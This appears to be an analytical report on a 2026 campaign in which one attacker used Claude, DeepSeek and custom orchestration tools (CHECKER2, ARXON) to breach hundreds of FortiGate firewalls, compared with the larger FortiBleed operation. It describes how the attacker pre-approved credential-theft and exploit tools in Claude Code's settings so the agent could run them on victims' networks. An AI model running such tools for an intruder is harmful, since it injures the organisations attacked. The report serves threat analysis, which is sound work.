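The attacker got far into poorly defended networks and stole complete credential databases, so the "shallow" rating makes more sense as a description of how the attacker behaved when a network resisted. Cimpanu reports a widespread view among observers that the attacker was a low-skilled initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others. He considers this a fair reading of the evidence but reports no sale. A broker may earn more from ten easy networks than from one difficult one, so if the attacker was a broker, moving on quickly is weaker evidence of low skill than AWS suggests.

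### Speed, scale and skill

The AI plausibly made the attacker faster, but AWS published no timings. Following plans that didn't suit the network may also have used up some of the time saved.

The plans probably helped most by letting the attacker target more networks. One person would have struggled to plan attacks on hundreds of networks. With models drafting the plans, the attacker could make a reasonable attempt on each network and move on if it failed. Inaccurate success rates did limited harm because there were many other networks to try.

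Any gain in skill was limited. The attacker could already run standard attack tools, so some of the commands in the plans may only have saved time looking them up. The models probably helped more by putting the steps in order, particularly in an Active Directory break-in, where each step depends on the one before. That help ended when the network differed from the one the plan described. To get more help, the attacker had to notice the difference and explain it to a model, which takes some of the skill the attacker lacked.

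The attacker's poor secrecy may be another example of this limit. The attacker used AI in every phase of the campaign but left the plans, the victims' passwords and the record of failures on a server that anyone could open. Commercial models can explain how to encrypt files and keep a server private, and neither task is difficult. The attacker may have been careless or may not have thought to ask a model how to do these things.

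## What independent researchers found on the same server

Anyone could open the attacker's server, and independent researchers did so as well as Amazon's analysts. On 21 February 2026, the day after Amazon's post, the security blog Cyber and Ramen published *LLMs in the Kill Chain*, an analysis of the exposed files. A second blog, Ctrl-Alt-Int3l, also investigated the campaign. According to Cimpanu, both blogs identified the AI services as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and DeepSeek, made by a Chinese company of the same name.

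The blog Cyber and Ramen examined the same server as Amazon. The IP address that Computing gives for the server in the blog post matches one of the two that Amazon lists for the attacker. A gap or a misleading note in the files would have affected both analyses, so the blog's findings aren't an independent observation of the attacker. The blog mainly added details that Amazon had left out, including how two of the attacker's programs worked, the log of one large run, and a settings file for the attacker's coding agent.

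### Claude, DeepSeek and the work each did

The files on the server are stronger evidence that Claude was used in the campaign than any judgment about coding style could be. They include Claude's output, the attacker's prompts, and a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The evidence for DeepSeek comes from logs, which, according to Computing, also pointed to other commercial AI providers. This is consistent with AWS's count of "at least two".

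The accounts differ on how the attacker divided the work between DeepSeek and Claude. codexcg (2026), a consultancy's blog, describes DeepSeek as the planner, while Cimpanu says it wrote scripts. They agree that Claude worked on vulnerability assessments, which are reports on a network's weaknesses and how serious they are.

| Account | DeepSeek's work | Claude's work |
|---|---|---|
| Cimpanu | Wrote scripts for reconnaissance and for extracting configuration files | Wrote scripts for vulnerability assessments and ran attack tools |
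| codexcg | Wrote attack plans from reconnaissance data | Produced vulnerability assessments through its coding agent, which in some cases had permission to run attack tools |
| CyberInsider | Wrote plans, ranked targets and assessed vulnerabilities through the attacker's MCP server | The same, plus a coding agent with permission to run attack tools |

Cybersecurity News (2026) describes Claude's part the same way codexcg does. These accounts can all be true, since one service can write both scripts and plans, and the attacker's software could query either one. But AWS described a main service that did most of the work and a second one that helped when the attacker was stuck, and the accounts make it hard to tell which was Claude and which was DeepSeek. So it is unclear which company's model helped the attacker more.

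The Hacker News wrote that Amazon had identified Claude and DeepSeek, but AWS's post names neither. CRN asked Fortinet for comment and had received no answer when it published. Cimpanu, Computing, CyberInsider and Williams report no comment from Anthropic or DeepSeek. A response from either company could have answered many of the open questions, because commercial AI providers can usually see an account's requests and the model's replies.

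### How CHECKER2 and ARXON worked together

The two main parts of the attacker's custom system were CHECKER2, a program that collected information from inside victims' networks, and ARXON, the MCP server.

CHECKER2 was an orchestrator, a program that starts and tracks other programs. According to CyberInsider, it took a FortiGate configuration file for each target, tried to connect to the network through the VPN, mapped the network if it got in, and passed the results to ARXON. It handled targets in batches using containers, which keep programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. Running programs side by side like this doesn't require AI, and it saves time. If each network took an hour, 2,516 targets would take 105 days one at a time but just over five days at 20 at a time.

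CHECKER2 probably was, or included, the Go version of the reconnaissance tool that AWS described. Williams and AWS list the same main steps, including sorting networks by size and using the same two open-source scanners. If they are the same program, the signs of AI authorship that AWS reported also apply to CHECKER2.

ARXON was a Python program that sent CHECKER2's results to the models, along with stolen passwords and routing data. The models returned attack plans, target rankings and vulnerability assessments, sometimes during an intrusion. ARXON passed on everything the scanners had found, so the attacker didn't have to describe each network to a chatbot by hand and risk leaving out details they didn't recognise as important.

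ARXON also kept a lasting store of knowledge about the targets, according to Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*. A model has no access to an earlier conversation unless software supplies it again. With past analysis stored, one person handling hundreds of networks could leave one for a week and come back without starting over. A mistake in the stored analysis would also carry over to the next plan.

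CyberInsider describes how this worked against an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The attacker logged in to the company's firewall with a read-only technical support account, which was enough to copy the whole configuration file. Two scripts then probably decrypted the passwords in it, which gave the attacker working Active Directory logins. The attacker connected through the VPN, explored the internal network and fed the results to ARXON. The attacker used the models only in this last step, unless one of them had written the decryption scripts. Ampcus Cyber also lists a telecoms company in Turkey and a media company in Asia among the confirmed victims.

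### From a public tool to a custom one

In December 2025 the attacker was using HexStrike, a free, publicly available tool that connects models to hacking software through an MCP server. Williams reports that they had moved from it to ARXON within eight weeks. Cyber and Ramen therefore dates the start of the campaign to December, when the attacker was still experimenting.

The eight weeks don't show how fast AI lets someone build an attack system, because the attacker may have spent a few days of them on ARXON or nearly all of them. The accounts also don't estimate how long a programmer without AI would have needed. The attacker had already used HexStrike, a working example of the idea, before building their own version. Copying a design is easier than inventing one, particularly for someone who can show the original to a coding agent and ask for something similar. HexStrike's code was public,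 so the attacker could have done this, although no account reports that they did.

Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI on the same server in late January, so the attacker was apparently still trying other people's tools while developing their own.

We don't know why the attacker built a custom system. One plausible reason is that HexStrike is meant for general security testing, whereas this attacker wanted to do the same few things with each of many FortiGate configuration files. If so, the custom system mainly increased the scale of the attacks. Comparing the December attacks with the later ones could test this, but the published accounts don't report how many networks the attacker entered with HexStrike.

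### Why the two counts don't give a success rate

The log of one CHECKER2 run lists 2,516 targets in 106 countries, and AWS counted more than 600 compromised devices in over 55 countries. The two figures measure different things, so dividing 600 by 2,516 to get 24% does not give the share of attacks that worked.

After the break-ins that AWS counted, CHECKER2 tried to use a firewall's settings to enter the network behind it. The log also covers a single run, while AWS's figure covers more than five weeks. No published list shows how many of the 600 firewalls were among the 2,516 targets.

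The accounts differ on what counted as a target. Computing and Williams call them "potential targets", which could mean any firewall the attacker hoped to enter. CyberInsider says that CHECKER2 worked through thousands of stolen configuration files, one for each target. If that is right, the attacker had many more files than the number of breached firewalls AWS counted. Some firewalls may have appeared in the log more than once, AWS may have counted only the breaches it could confirm, or the attacker may have obtained some of the files elsewhere.

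Neither of the attack's two success rates can be calculated from the published accounts. The first is the share of firewalls on which a guessed password worked, but no account gives the number of firewalls the attacker tried. The second is the share of CHECKER2's targets where it connected to the internal network. The press accounts of the log give only the number of targets, though the log itself may contain the number of successful connections.

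Other coverage inflated the numbers. VPN Central's *AI-Powered Attacks Hit FortiGate VPNs Using DeepSeek and Claude Automation* says a single operator "controls thousands", apparently counting every target as a victim. CSO Online's *Russian group uses AI to exploit weakly-protected Fortinet firewalls, says Amazon* (2026) says the attacker compromised Active Directory at hundreds of organisations, but AWS had written only "multiple".

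### Was the AI an assistant or an autonomous hacker?

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command that could change something, but the user can approve commands in advance in a settings file. The attacker used this file to approve tools that steal stored passwords from Windows servers, run programs on other machines, exploit known vulnerabilities and crack passwords.

This permission shows only what Claude was allowed to do, but several accounts treated it as evidence that Claude had carried out attacks by itself. VPN Central wrote that Claude both writes and runs exploits. Williams reported accurately that the attacker had approved the tools in advance "in some instances", then referred to "this automated lateral movement" as though it had certainly happened.

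A record of the commands Claude Code ran and their results, or matching traces on a victim's machines, would prove that it ran attack tools against victims' networks. The folders of Claude's output may well contain such a record, but CyberInsider, Computing, codexcg and Williams don't quote one. Cimpanu says the attacker did use Claude this way. He may have relied on evidence in the two blogs that the others left out, or he may have taken the permission to run the tools as proof that Claude ran them.

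Claude Code probably ran at least some of the tools. According to CyberInsider, the permissions in the file included Active Directory logins. A login works only in the organisation it came from, so the attacker must have had a particular network in mind. Claude Code can also add a command to its list of permissions when a user approves it and chooses not to be asked again, which would leave entries containing a victim's login. The attacker could have written these entries in advance instead. It is unknown how often Claude Code ran the tools or how often it succeeded.

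Approving each command might not have given this attacker much control anyway, because a person who can't tell whether a command is sensible will tend to approve it. Approving tools in advance mainly saves the attacker time, since the agent can keep working on one network while the attacker deals with another or sleeps.

An agent that runs commands can see the error messages and try something else. That would partly make up for the attacker's trouble adapting when an attack failed, which AWS considered their main weakness. But the attacker's notes record repeated failures against well-defended systems. Claude Code may have worked unattended on only a few networks, or it may have done no better than the attacker when the vulnerabilities had been patched.

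The strongest reason to call the AI an assistant is that a person set the goals. The attacker decided to target FortiGate firewalls with weak passwords, built or commissioned the system used to attack them, and gave up on networks that were hard to breach. No account describes a model starting the campaign or choosing its purpose.

An automated search found the victims' firewalls, and the models then had some influence over what happened next, because they ranked targets for the attacker. Williams also reports that the AI's plans included backup servers as targets. The attacker may have asked for that, or a model may have suggested it as the usual next step and the attacker agreed. In the second case, the attacker would have chosen the general aim, but some of the intermediate goals would have come from the model.

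Cyber and Ramen describes a likely single operator who managed several intrusions at once "with analytical support at every stage". This fits most of the evidence better than Williams's phrase "fully automated", but it may slightly understate Claude's role, since running attack tools is more than analysis. Nick Harris, the security chief quoted by Williams, rejected the idea that AI was part of the attack path at all. That is hard to defend if Claude Code ran even one of the tools on a victim's network. Claude is best described as an assistant to which the attacker had probably handed over some of the hands-on work.

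### Does "low-skilled" fit the person who built this?

AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, which much of the coverage shortened to "low-skilled". The custom system makes that label look odd, since many computer professionals have never built anything like it. The system connected programs written in two languages, handled thousands of targets, and sent the results to at least two AI services.

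The attacker needed some skill even if AI wrote every line, because a complete beginner would probably not have known what to ask for. The attacker had to learn that tools like HexStrike existed, see how a custom version could be useful, notice when parts of it didn't work, and keep it running for weeks.

However, a coding agent can also do much of this. It can suggest a design, write the programs, install the software they need and fix errors that the user pastes in without understanding them. Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told CSO Online that the attacker had probably used AI to make crude but effective tools, much as an ordinary user can vibe code an app for one narrow purpose. Such an app may be useful even if its maker can't program.

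The code itself is poor evidence of whether the attacker was skilled. AWS took its crudeness as a sign that a model wrote it. If so, its faults are mostly the model's, and they don't show that the attacker was a bad programmer.

An example with invented percentages shows how large the error could be. Suppose that 80% of unskilled attackers who write their own code produce crude code, and only 10% of skilled ones do. Finding crude code would then multiply the odds that the attacker is unskilled by eight. Now suppose that both kinds of attacker have a model write the code and make little effort to tidy it. Perhaps 80% of the unskilled ones and 60% of the skilled ones would end up with crude code, since the skilled ones would catch a few more of the faults. Finding crude code would then raise the odds by only a third. For anyone who thinks AI wrote the code, the second calculation is the right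 one.

That the system worked doesn't show that the attacker was skilled, because a model might have been able to build it for an unskilled user.

AWS had better evidence of the attacker's low skill than the code. The attacker asked a model how to get past obstacles, recorded repeated failures, and left everything on an open server. This suggests they were weak at breaking into defended networks and at keeping secrets, but they could still have been fairly good at organising software and finding new tools to try. "Low-skilled" is therefore a reasonable description of the attacker as an intruder, but nobody has shown that they were low-skilled at building automated systems.

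The answer affects how much uplift the case demonstrates. If the attacker asked for something that could process stolen firewall settings and a model worked out the rest, AI gave them a system they couldn't have built, which is a large gain in skill. If the attacker specified the containers, the stages and the store of past analysis, AI mostly saved them time writing code. The prompts on the server could show which happened, because they record what the attacker asked for and how precisely. Computing and CyberInsider report that the server held prompts, but neither quotes any.

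## What commentators concluded about AI and unskilled criminals

The attacker's files do not establish how much the attacker could have done without AI. Security experts began offering their own judgments within days of Amazon's post. Their experience helps them recognise which parts of an attack are ordinary, but it helps less in judging what this attacker could have done alone, because experts rarely find out whether such judgments were right.

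CSO Online quoted Jeff Pollard of the research firm Forrester and Fernando Montenegro of Futurum only four days after Amazon's post. Williams quoted Nick Harris of Assured, Rik Turner of Omdia and Rishi Kaushal of the security company Entrust about three weeks later. Neither article describes any of the five experts examining the attacker's files. They were mostly interpreting the same few published findings, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be.

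### A lower barrier to entry

Commentators most often concluded that AI makes it easier to become a capable cybercriminal. Moses wrote in the AWS post that commercial AI services "can lower the technical barrier to entry". Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, made a stronger claim in a LinkedIn post quoted by CRN, calling the campaign part of a pattern of AI lowering that barrier. Pollard and Harris agreed. Although Harris otherwise played down AI's role, he told Williams that the big concern was AI reducing the skill needed for this type of attack.

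This case is enough to support Moses's claim about what AI "can" do for unskilled criminals. An attacker of low to medium ability ended up with a large custom toolkit, at least partly written by AI models, and several organisations' complete credential databases. More cases are needed to support Schmidt's claim of a "pattern". AWS says it has been tracking such a trend closely, but its post describes only this campaign.

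Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) lists three other cases. A group linked to China used Claude Code for espionage, one person used a model to produce VoidLink, an advanced piece of malware, and the security company Darktrace caught malware that it believed was entirely AI-generated. These cases are evidence that several kinds of attackers use AI, but they are weaker evidence about unskilled criminals, because an espionage group is not a beginner and it is hard to judge from a malware sample how skilled its maker was.

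Published cases may also make AI look like a tool mainly for unskilled criminals, even if skilled ones gain just as much from it. Researchers could study this attacker's use of AI because the attacker left the files on an open server. Criminals who hide their files are less likely to become case studies, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented. AWS expects AI-assisted attacks to increase from both skilled and unskilled attackers.

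The case also supports only the narrower claim about lower barriers to cybercrime, that AI lets existing criminals of modest ability do more. Finding out whether AI attracts new criminals would require research on many offenders, such as studies of criminal forums.

Pollard added that AI raises the potential consequences of attacks. Total damage does rise if AI lets one attacker reach more victims. But the case gives no reason to think each victim suffers more, since a stolen credential database is equally dangerous whether or not a model helped steal it.

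### Faster and cheaper attacks

Kaushal, Entrust's chief information officer, put the second conclusion most clearly, telling Williams that the attackers "didn't become smarter" and had only become faster and cheaper. Arete, which helps victims respond to break-ins, similarly concludes in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* that AI improves efficiency at scale but doesn't replace technical skill. Moses took much the same view, telling CSO Online that AI "simply amplified their efficiency".

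The attacker's repeated failures against patched systems fit this view well. The evidence for "faster and cheaper" is weaker. AWS didn't publish what the attacker spent on AI, what the campaign earned or how long any part of it took, so the claim is a plausible inference that nobody has tested with measurements.

AI can also draw more people into crime without making anyone more skilled, by reducing the time an attack takes. Suppose one in 20 poorly protected networks gives an attacker access worth $2,000, so each attempt earns $100 on average. If an attempt takes a full day, few people would bother. If AI reduces that to an hour, the attacker earns $100 an hour, which could tempt people who already had the ability.

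Commentators disagree mainly about whether AI gives attackers new abilities as well as speeding up their work. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026) takes both positions within two paragraphs. It first cites Google's view that criminals use AI to speed up and expand their operations without finding novel uses for it. It then argues that AI is giving novices capabilities that were previously out of their reach.

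Both can be right, because a method the security industry already knows may be new to the person using it. In this case, the most likely new ability is writing programs and connecting them. An attacker who has a model write a program they couldn't have written themselves can do something they couldn't do before. That is a gain in skill by the definition used for uplift, although Kaushal is right that it doesn't make the attacker any smarter.

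Turner, Omdia's chief cybersecurity analyst, said that AI helps with the volume, velocity and variety of attacks. Gains in volume and velocity are plausible here, although a comparison with campaigns run without AI would better show how much of the scale was due to AI. The case is evidence against a gain in variety. Turner said that attackers can now quickly change their methods and evade defenders, but this attacker repeated a few standard methods and moved on when they failed.

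Turner's example, using AI to vary password guesses faster, is the weakest part of the argument because ordinary programs already did this almost instantly. An attacker guessing passwords on a live firewall is limited by how quickly the firewall responds and how many wrong guesses it allows before blocking further attempts, and AI changes neither. This attacker also relied on commonly reused passwords, so there was little need to invent variations.

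AI could help with guessing in other ways, for example by suggesting passwords based on a company's name and products, but no account reports that the attacker did this. Planning attacks on hundreds of networks would have been a better example for Turner.

### Ordinary automation made easier

Harris thought "clickbait" had exaggerated AI's part in the attack. He believed the attacker had automated standard methods, and AI had made that more efficient. He also pointed out that the poor code might have caused the attacker problems later. In *A week of AI mishaps and skulduggery*, the podcast hosts Wilson, Boileau and Gray linked to a blunter comment that the attacker "ran existing tools.... but with a cool dashboard".

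The sceptics are right that the methods were not new. The blog Cyber and Ramen agreed that every tool it observed was already well documented, but still considered the campaign significant because of how one person had probably used models to run it. The two sides largely agree about what happened, but disagree about whether an attack has to use a new method to be important, or whether it is enough that a less capable person can now carry out an old one.

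Harris's comments support both positions. If AI reduces the skill needed for this type of attack, as he told Williams, then AI matters even when the attack is ordinary, because old methods still harm victims.

Cimpanu reported many opinions on social media and a general consensus that the attacker wasn't particularly sophisticated. He didn't name or count the people who held this view, so it is best read as an experienced reporter's impression. AWS agreed that the attacker had limited ability, but took this as evidence of how much AI must have contributed, while sceptics took it as evidence of how easy the attack was.

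The attacker's low skill doesn't show which of them is right, because an unskilled attacker could succeed through AI, free attack tools, badly protected victims or some combination. Amazon's argument holds only if a similar attacker would have done much worse without AI. Experiments with novices can test part of that assumption, but the commentators had no such comparison for this campaign.

### How the story grew in retelling

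Harris had good reason to complain about the coverage. Computing used "AI-powered hacker" in its headline and called the campaign a "chilling demonstration". SecurityWeek titled its article *Hundreds of FortiGate Firewalls Hacked in AI-Powered Attacks*. "AI-powered" can describe anything from a person who asks a chatbot for scripts to a model that breaks into networks on its own. Both articles explained that the attacker had relied on exposed management pages and weak passwords, so the headlines were more misleading than the reporting.

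CSO Online made the most serious numerical error. It reported that the attacker had compromised Active Directory at hundreds of organisations, where AWS had said "multiple". The writer may have confused the number of breached firewalls with the number of networks the attacker took over. The error matters because hundreds of takeovers would suggest that the attacker usually succeeded after getting past the firewall, whereas AWS found repeated failures. Security Boulevard kept AWS's wording, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote "multiple victims".

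Some outlets misreported the attack. CybersecAsia's *AI-augmented hackers target firewalls worldwide using exposed interfaces and weak credentials* (2026) reported that the attacker had "attempted to compromise" more than 600 of Amazon's own firewalls. AWS had described successful break-ins, not just attempts, and had seen no sign that its own infrastructure was involved.

TechRadar described the "Russian-speaking" attacker as a "Russian hacker", and CSO Online's headline referred to a "Russian group". Many people outside Russia speak Russian, and AWS thought the attacker might be one person. Bloomberg was more careful, describing a small group "or possibly just one person".

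OODA Loop's *Hundreds of FortiGate Firewalls Hacked in AI-Powered Attacks* opens by saying that the campaign used AI "to exploit vulnerabilities", then explains that the attackers exploited no software vulnerabilities. A weak password is a vulnerability in the everyday sense, but someone who read only the opening might conclude that AI had found a flaw in the firewall. Finding one would have taken far more ability than AWS attributed to the attacker or the models.

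Other accounts overstated how much the attack depended on AI. The OECD entry calls AI "pivotal" and "integral to the attack's success", which implies that the attack would have failed without it. AWS wrote only that AI helped the attacker exploit basic weaknesses at scale. The OECD labels this part of the entry as AI-generated and warns that the database doesn't represent its official views.

Williams called the scale of the attack "unprecedented", which also goes further than AWS's claim that it would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. Both claims can be checked against earlier campaigns. If a large team had already carried out attacks on this scale, AI would have changed only how many people were needed.

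### A higher standard of security

Montenegro told CSO Online that AI-assisted attacks are quickly raising the standard for acceptable security, and that organisations will have to put more effort into removing weak practices. He also warned against assuming that basic security is easy, because most security teams have small budgets and many competing priorities that outsiders don't see. Moses similarly attributed weak security to old systems and limited resources more than to a lack of knowledge.

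The FortiGate campaign is an awkward example of a rising security standard, because the victims hadn't met the old one. Experts advised against reused passwords and exposed management pages long before criminals had AI. An editor at SANS, a company that trains security professionals, said of the case that such weaknesses are a problem whatever tools attackers use. Pollard thought the campaign made basic security measures more important, but that doesn't mean the measures themselves have become stricter.

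Montenegro's claim is stronger if it is read as a claim about time. The SANS editor added that attackers are getting better at finding weaknesses and exploiting them quickly, so there is less time before someone notices a mistake. An organisation that once got away with leaving a management page exposed for a few months might now have only weeks to fix it. Kaushal's point about cheaper attacks leads to a similar conclusion, since small organisations that weren't worth a criminal's time may become worth attacking. In both cases, the official advice stays the same, but ignoring it becomes more dangerous.

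It is harder to show that AI is responsible for the danger. CSO Online cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which, in a report on 750 incidents, blamed basic failings such as weak logins and badly configured systems more than AI. The much larger FortiBleed campaign is strong evidence that many owners still had poorly protected logins, but the number of victims doesn't show how much AI contributed.

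The commentators' shared practical conclusion is that organisations should put basic protections in place first, because those protections stopped this attacker.

### What the speakers had to gain

Almost everyone quoted on the case works for a business that sells security or advice about it. These businesses can gain customers by warning that AI is making attacks more common.

| Speaker | Employer's business | Conclusion that suits the business |
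|---|---|---|
| Moses and Schmidt | Amazon sells cloud computing, security tools and AI services | Defenders benefit from AI too |
| Kaushal | Entrust sells identity and encryption products | Organisations need closer checks on who is logging in |
| Pollard, Turner and Montenegro | Forrester, Omdia and Futurum sell research and advice | AI is changing the threats that organisations face |
| The SANS editor | SANS sells security training | Organisations have less time to notice their mistakes |
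| Arete | Arete sells help with break-ins | Intrusion attempts will probably become more common |

Harris has a different connection, because his employer, Assured, published the article in which Williams quoted him.

Amazon's interests are the most complicated. The AWS post recommends several of Amazon's own security products to AWS customers, although most of its advice doesn't depend on buying them. AWS also offers FortiGate firewalls on its online marketplace page, *Fortinet*, which gives Amazon a reason to prefer blaming weak passwords rather than the product. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, and the attacker used Anthropic's Claude. The AWS post doesn't name the AI services or explain why it left them out. None of this shows that Amazon distorted its findings, and the independent analyses of the server support its main account.

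Statements that work against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. Amazon reported the attacker's failures in detail, although leaving them out would have made the threat look greater. Arete could have presented AI as a substitute for skill but chose not to. Predictions that attacks will increase deserve more caution, because they help sell security products and the speakers lose little if the predictions are wrong.

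AI companies have the opposite incentive, since they would look better if their models had contributed little to the attack. But CSO Online, CRN and Williams quote nobody from Anthropic or DeepSeek, so most people in the published debate had something to gain from the threat being taken seriously.

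## Other intrusions, with and without AI

Amazon claims that a campaign of this size once needed a larger and more skilled team. There is no record of this attacker working without AI, so the best way to test that claim is to look at other intrusions. Some show how far criminals can get with stolen passwords and ordinary software. Others show what AI has done for attackers who were more capable than this one, or more determined to get into a particular network.

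### How AI can multiply victims without improving the attacker

The number of victims in a campaign like this depends on three things:

victims = targets tried × chance of entry × chance of getting further

Here a target is a firewall, entry means logging in to it, and a victim is an organisation whose internal systems the attacker then takes over. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

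| Situation | Targets tried | Chance of entry | Chance of getting further | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| AI helps the attacker try more targets | 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 50 |
| AI makes the attacker better inside networks | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |

An attacker who tries ten times as many targets gets ten times as many victims without being any better at breaking in. Someone who saw only the totals might well think an attacker with 50 victims was more skilled than one with 10.

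The FortiGate campaign breached about 600 firewalls in 39 days, or roughly 15 a day. That is few for a password-guessing program but a lot for a person who then has to explore the network behind each firewall. Suppose exploring a network by hand takes two hours and the attacker works ten hours a day. They could explore five of each day's 15 networks. If AI-written tools cut the time to 40 minutes, they could explore all 15 and would take control of three times as many, even if their chance of success in each network stayed the same.

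In the formula, this would look like a higher chance of getting further, because the attacker would no longer leave most of the breached firewalls unused. The number of victims therefore doesn't show whether the attacker became more capable or saved time. The number of networks the attacker explored would help, but AWS didn't publish it. Its description of the campaign as an "AI-powered assembly line for cybercrime" fits the time-saving explanation better.

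### FortiBleed, a much larger campaign against the same firewalls

The FortiBleed campaign is the obvious comparison because it also targeted FortiGate firewalls with poorly protected logins. SOCRadar's *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026) traces it back to at least February 2026, the month in which Amazon's analysts last saw the AI-assisted attacker active.

The FortiBleed group began with usernames and passwords from earlier leaks, and probably bought more. *FortiBleed Exposes Global Credential-Spraying Operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group scanned 320,777 FortiGate login pages and tried 3,639 username and password pairs on them, more than a billion combinations. An attacker needs computers and time to work through a fixed list like this, but doesn't need AI.

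The group then used a diagnostic function built into the firewalls to record traffic passing through them, and extracted the logins of people on the networks behind them. The FortiGate attacker apparently did not do this. Some passwords were readable, and the group used rented graphics processors to recover what it could of the scrambled ones. This gave it more logins to try elsewhere, so each round of theft could lead to another. SOCRadar counted 659 rounds of collection between 31 May and 15 June.

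The group was also much larger. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) describes a spreadsheet in which more than 20 people tracked their targets. A few leaders did most of the important break-ins, specialists worked on exploits and infrastructure, and junior members and support staff did the rest. SOCRadar has high confidence that the group is linked to two ransomware operations, INC and Lynx.

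Its members don't seem to have been exceptional programmers. SOCRadar found no highly advanced development skills and noted that they rarely wrote code from scratch when a free library would do. Arctic Wolf, another security company that analysed the group's files, was more impressed by how well the parts worked together. The group cleaned its stolen data, checked which passwords worked and ranked victims by revenue. It therefore had much of what Amazon thought a campaign on this scale would once have required, namely more people, including specialists.

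### What the different FortiBleed counts measure

Published figures for FortiBleed range from a dozen to hundreds of thousands, mostly because sources counted different things at different times. CISA put the number of devices with leaked credentials at about 74,000, and UT Austin's *'FortiBleed' leak exposes credentials for nearly 74,000 firewalls* (2026) gives the exact figure as 73,932. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* (2026) has the highest count of devices with working logins. An early Arctic Wolf alert (2026) gave a range of 30,000 to 75,000 because researchers were using different datasets. SOCRadar (2026) later published figures for what happened after the logins.

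| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 430,000 | Firewalls the group targeted | SOCRadar |
| 237,330 | Working administrator logins in one of the group's files; a firewall can have several | SOCRadar |
| 86,644 | Devices with working logins | SOCRadar |
| About 74,000 | Devices with leaked credentials | CISA, UT Austin |
| 30,791 | Devices with confirmed logins in an early set of data | Arctic Wolf, citing SOCRadar |
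| More than 19,000 | Devices whose traffic the group was recording in June | SOCRadar |
| 409 | Targets with confirmed administrator access, out of about 11,250 login portals scanned | SOCRadar |
| 354 | Targets where the group gained full control of Active Directory | SOCRadar |
| At least 12 | Ransomware attacks that followed | SOCRadar |

The group had working logins for 86,644 firewalls, which is probably the closest equivalent to Amazon's 600 and about 144 times as many. The group had 20 people, so that is more than 4,000 firewalls each, and the FortiGate attacker's 600 is not remarkable even per person. The comparison is rough because Amazon counted devices it judged compromised, not working logins.

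Some of those logins may also have been stolen long before. Fortinet told ITPro, in *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices*, that the data was probably a mixture of credentials from previous incidents and the results of password guessing. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, replied that the group had also intercepted new passwords. Both statements can be true. An old password is just as dangerous if it still works, but the group deserves less credit for its long list of logins if other criminals had already stolen many of them.

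The lower figures better show where people were needed. The group had working logins for tens of thousands of firewalls, but SOCRadar confirmed full control of Active Directory at only 354 targets, less than half a percent of 86,644. Some of the gap must come from the limits of what SOCRadar could see, and some from the group's preference for wealthy victims. The gap still suggests that collecting logins was the easy part, and that even 20 people could follow up only a small share of them. AI could help most with the follow-up, because that is where attackers run out of time.

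Although 354 is 87% of 409, this doesn't show that the group nearly always succeeded once it had administrator access, because its members may have concentrated on targets that already looked promising. The spreadsheet also lists an exploit specialist who had attacked six targets and taken over one. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that specialists often fail too, so the FortiGate attacker's repeated failures were not necessarily a sign of unusual incompetence.

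### How much of FortiBleed depended on AI

At first FortiBleed looked like a good example of what criminals could do with ordinary software. Arctic Wolf took apart the program that extracted passwords from recorded traffic and found that it worked by recognising known data formats. The program carried the name CyberStrike, which is also the name of an open-source AI agent for security testing, and there were notes about AI testing among the files. Arctic Wolf concluded that the material showed extensive automation but did not prove that AI was making any decisions. (The FortiGate attacker's server ran a platform called CyberStrikeAI, but the similar name is no evidence that the two attackers were connected.)

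SOCRadar reached a different conclusion after it found a computer used by one of the group's main members, known as TOXMAN. According to SOCRadar, TOXMAN used AI to develop tools, help run attacks and look for new vulnerabilities. TOXMAN had paid for access to Claude and DeepSeek, the two models researchers identified in the FortiGate campaign, and used AI services to generate login-checking programs and attack instructions for the rest of the group.

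SOCRadar had better evidence because it had the files of the person who used the AI. Arctic Wolf was right about the files it had, since a finished program may contain no trace of the model that helped write it.

TOXMAN also built a system of 14 AI agents to search for unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. SOCRadar thinks it highly likely that TOXMAN found and exploited one in Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, but it was still investigating when it published. If SOCRadar is right, this is a much bigger step than anything in Amazon's report. Up-to-date software repeatedly stopped the FortiGate attacker, but owners can't install a fix for a vulnerability that developers don't know about.

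How much AI contributed to the campaign's size is harder to establish. The description of the Risky Business podcast episode *Fortibleed* (2026) refers to the use of AI in "all aspects of the campaign". SOCRadar, however, reports that other members explored victims' networks by hand, and its first report noted that the group still relied on manual work to sort its data. According to the spreadsheet, TOXMAN, the heaviest known user of AI, had made 480 login checks and gained administrator access to nine firewalls, while Scrooge, the group's apparent leader, had made 4,937 checks and gained access to 111. These totals understate AI's contribution, since others used the programs TOXMAN supplied.

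FortiBleed therefore can't serve as an example of a campaign without AI. It does show that scale also comes from a large stock of old passwords, owners who don't change them, rented computers and people to do the work.

### A mass theft before ChatGPT

A safer comparison has to come from before criminals had useful AI models, and ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022. In 2021, according to The CyberSec Guru's *FortiBleed*, someone leaked credentials for nearly 500,000 FortiGate VPN accounts, taken from vulnerable devices.

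The figure counts accounts, and a single firewall can serve many staff. But the theft would have involved fewer than 600 firewalls only if they averaged more than 800 accounts each. It probably involved more firewalls than the campaign Amazon reported, so Williams was wrong to call the later campaign's scale "unprecedented" if that meant the number of firewalls.

The thief used a vulnerability that reveals passwords on every device that has it, and so did not have to guess them as the FortiGate attacker did. In the formula, this greatly raises the chance of entry. But the FortiGate attacker went on to explore the networks, while the leaked credentials are evidence only of the theft.

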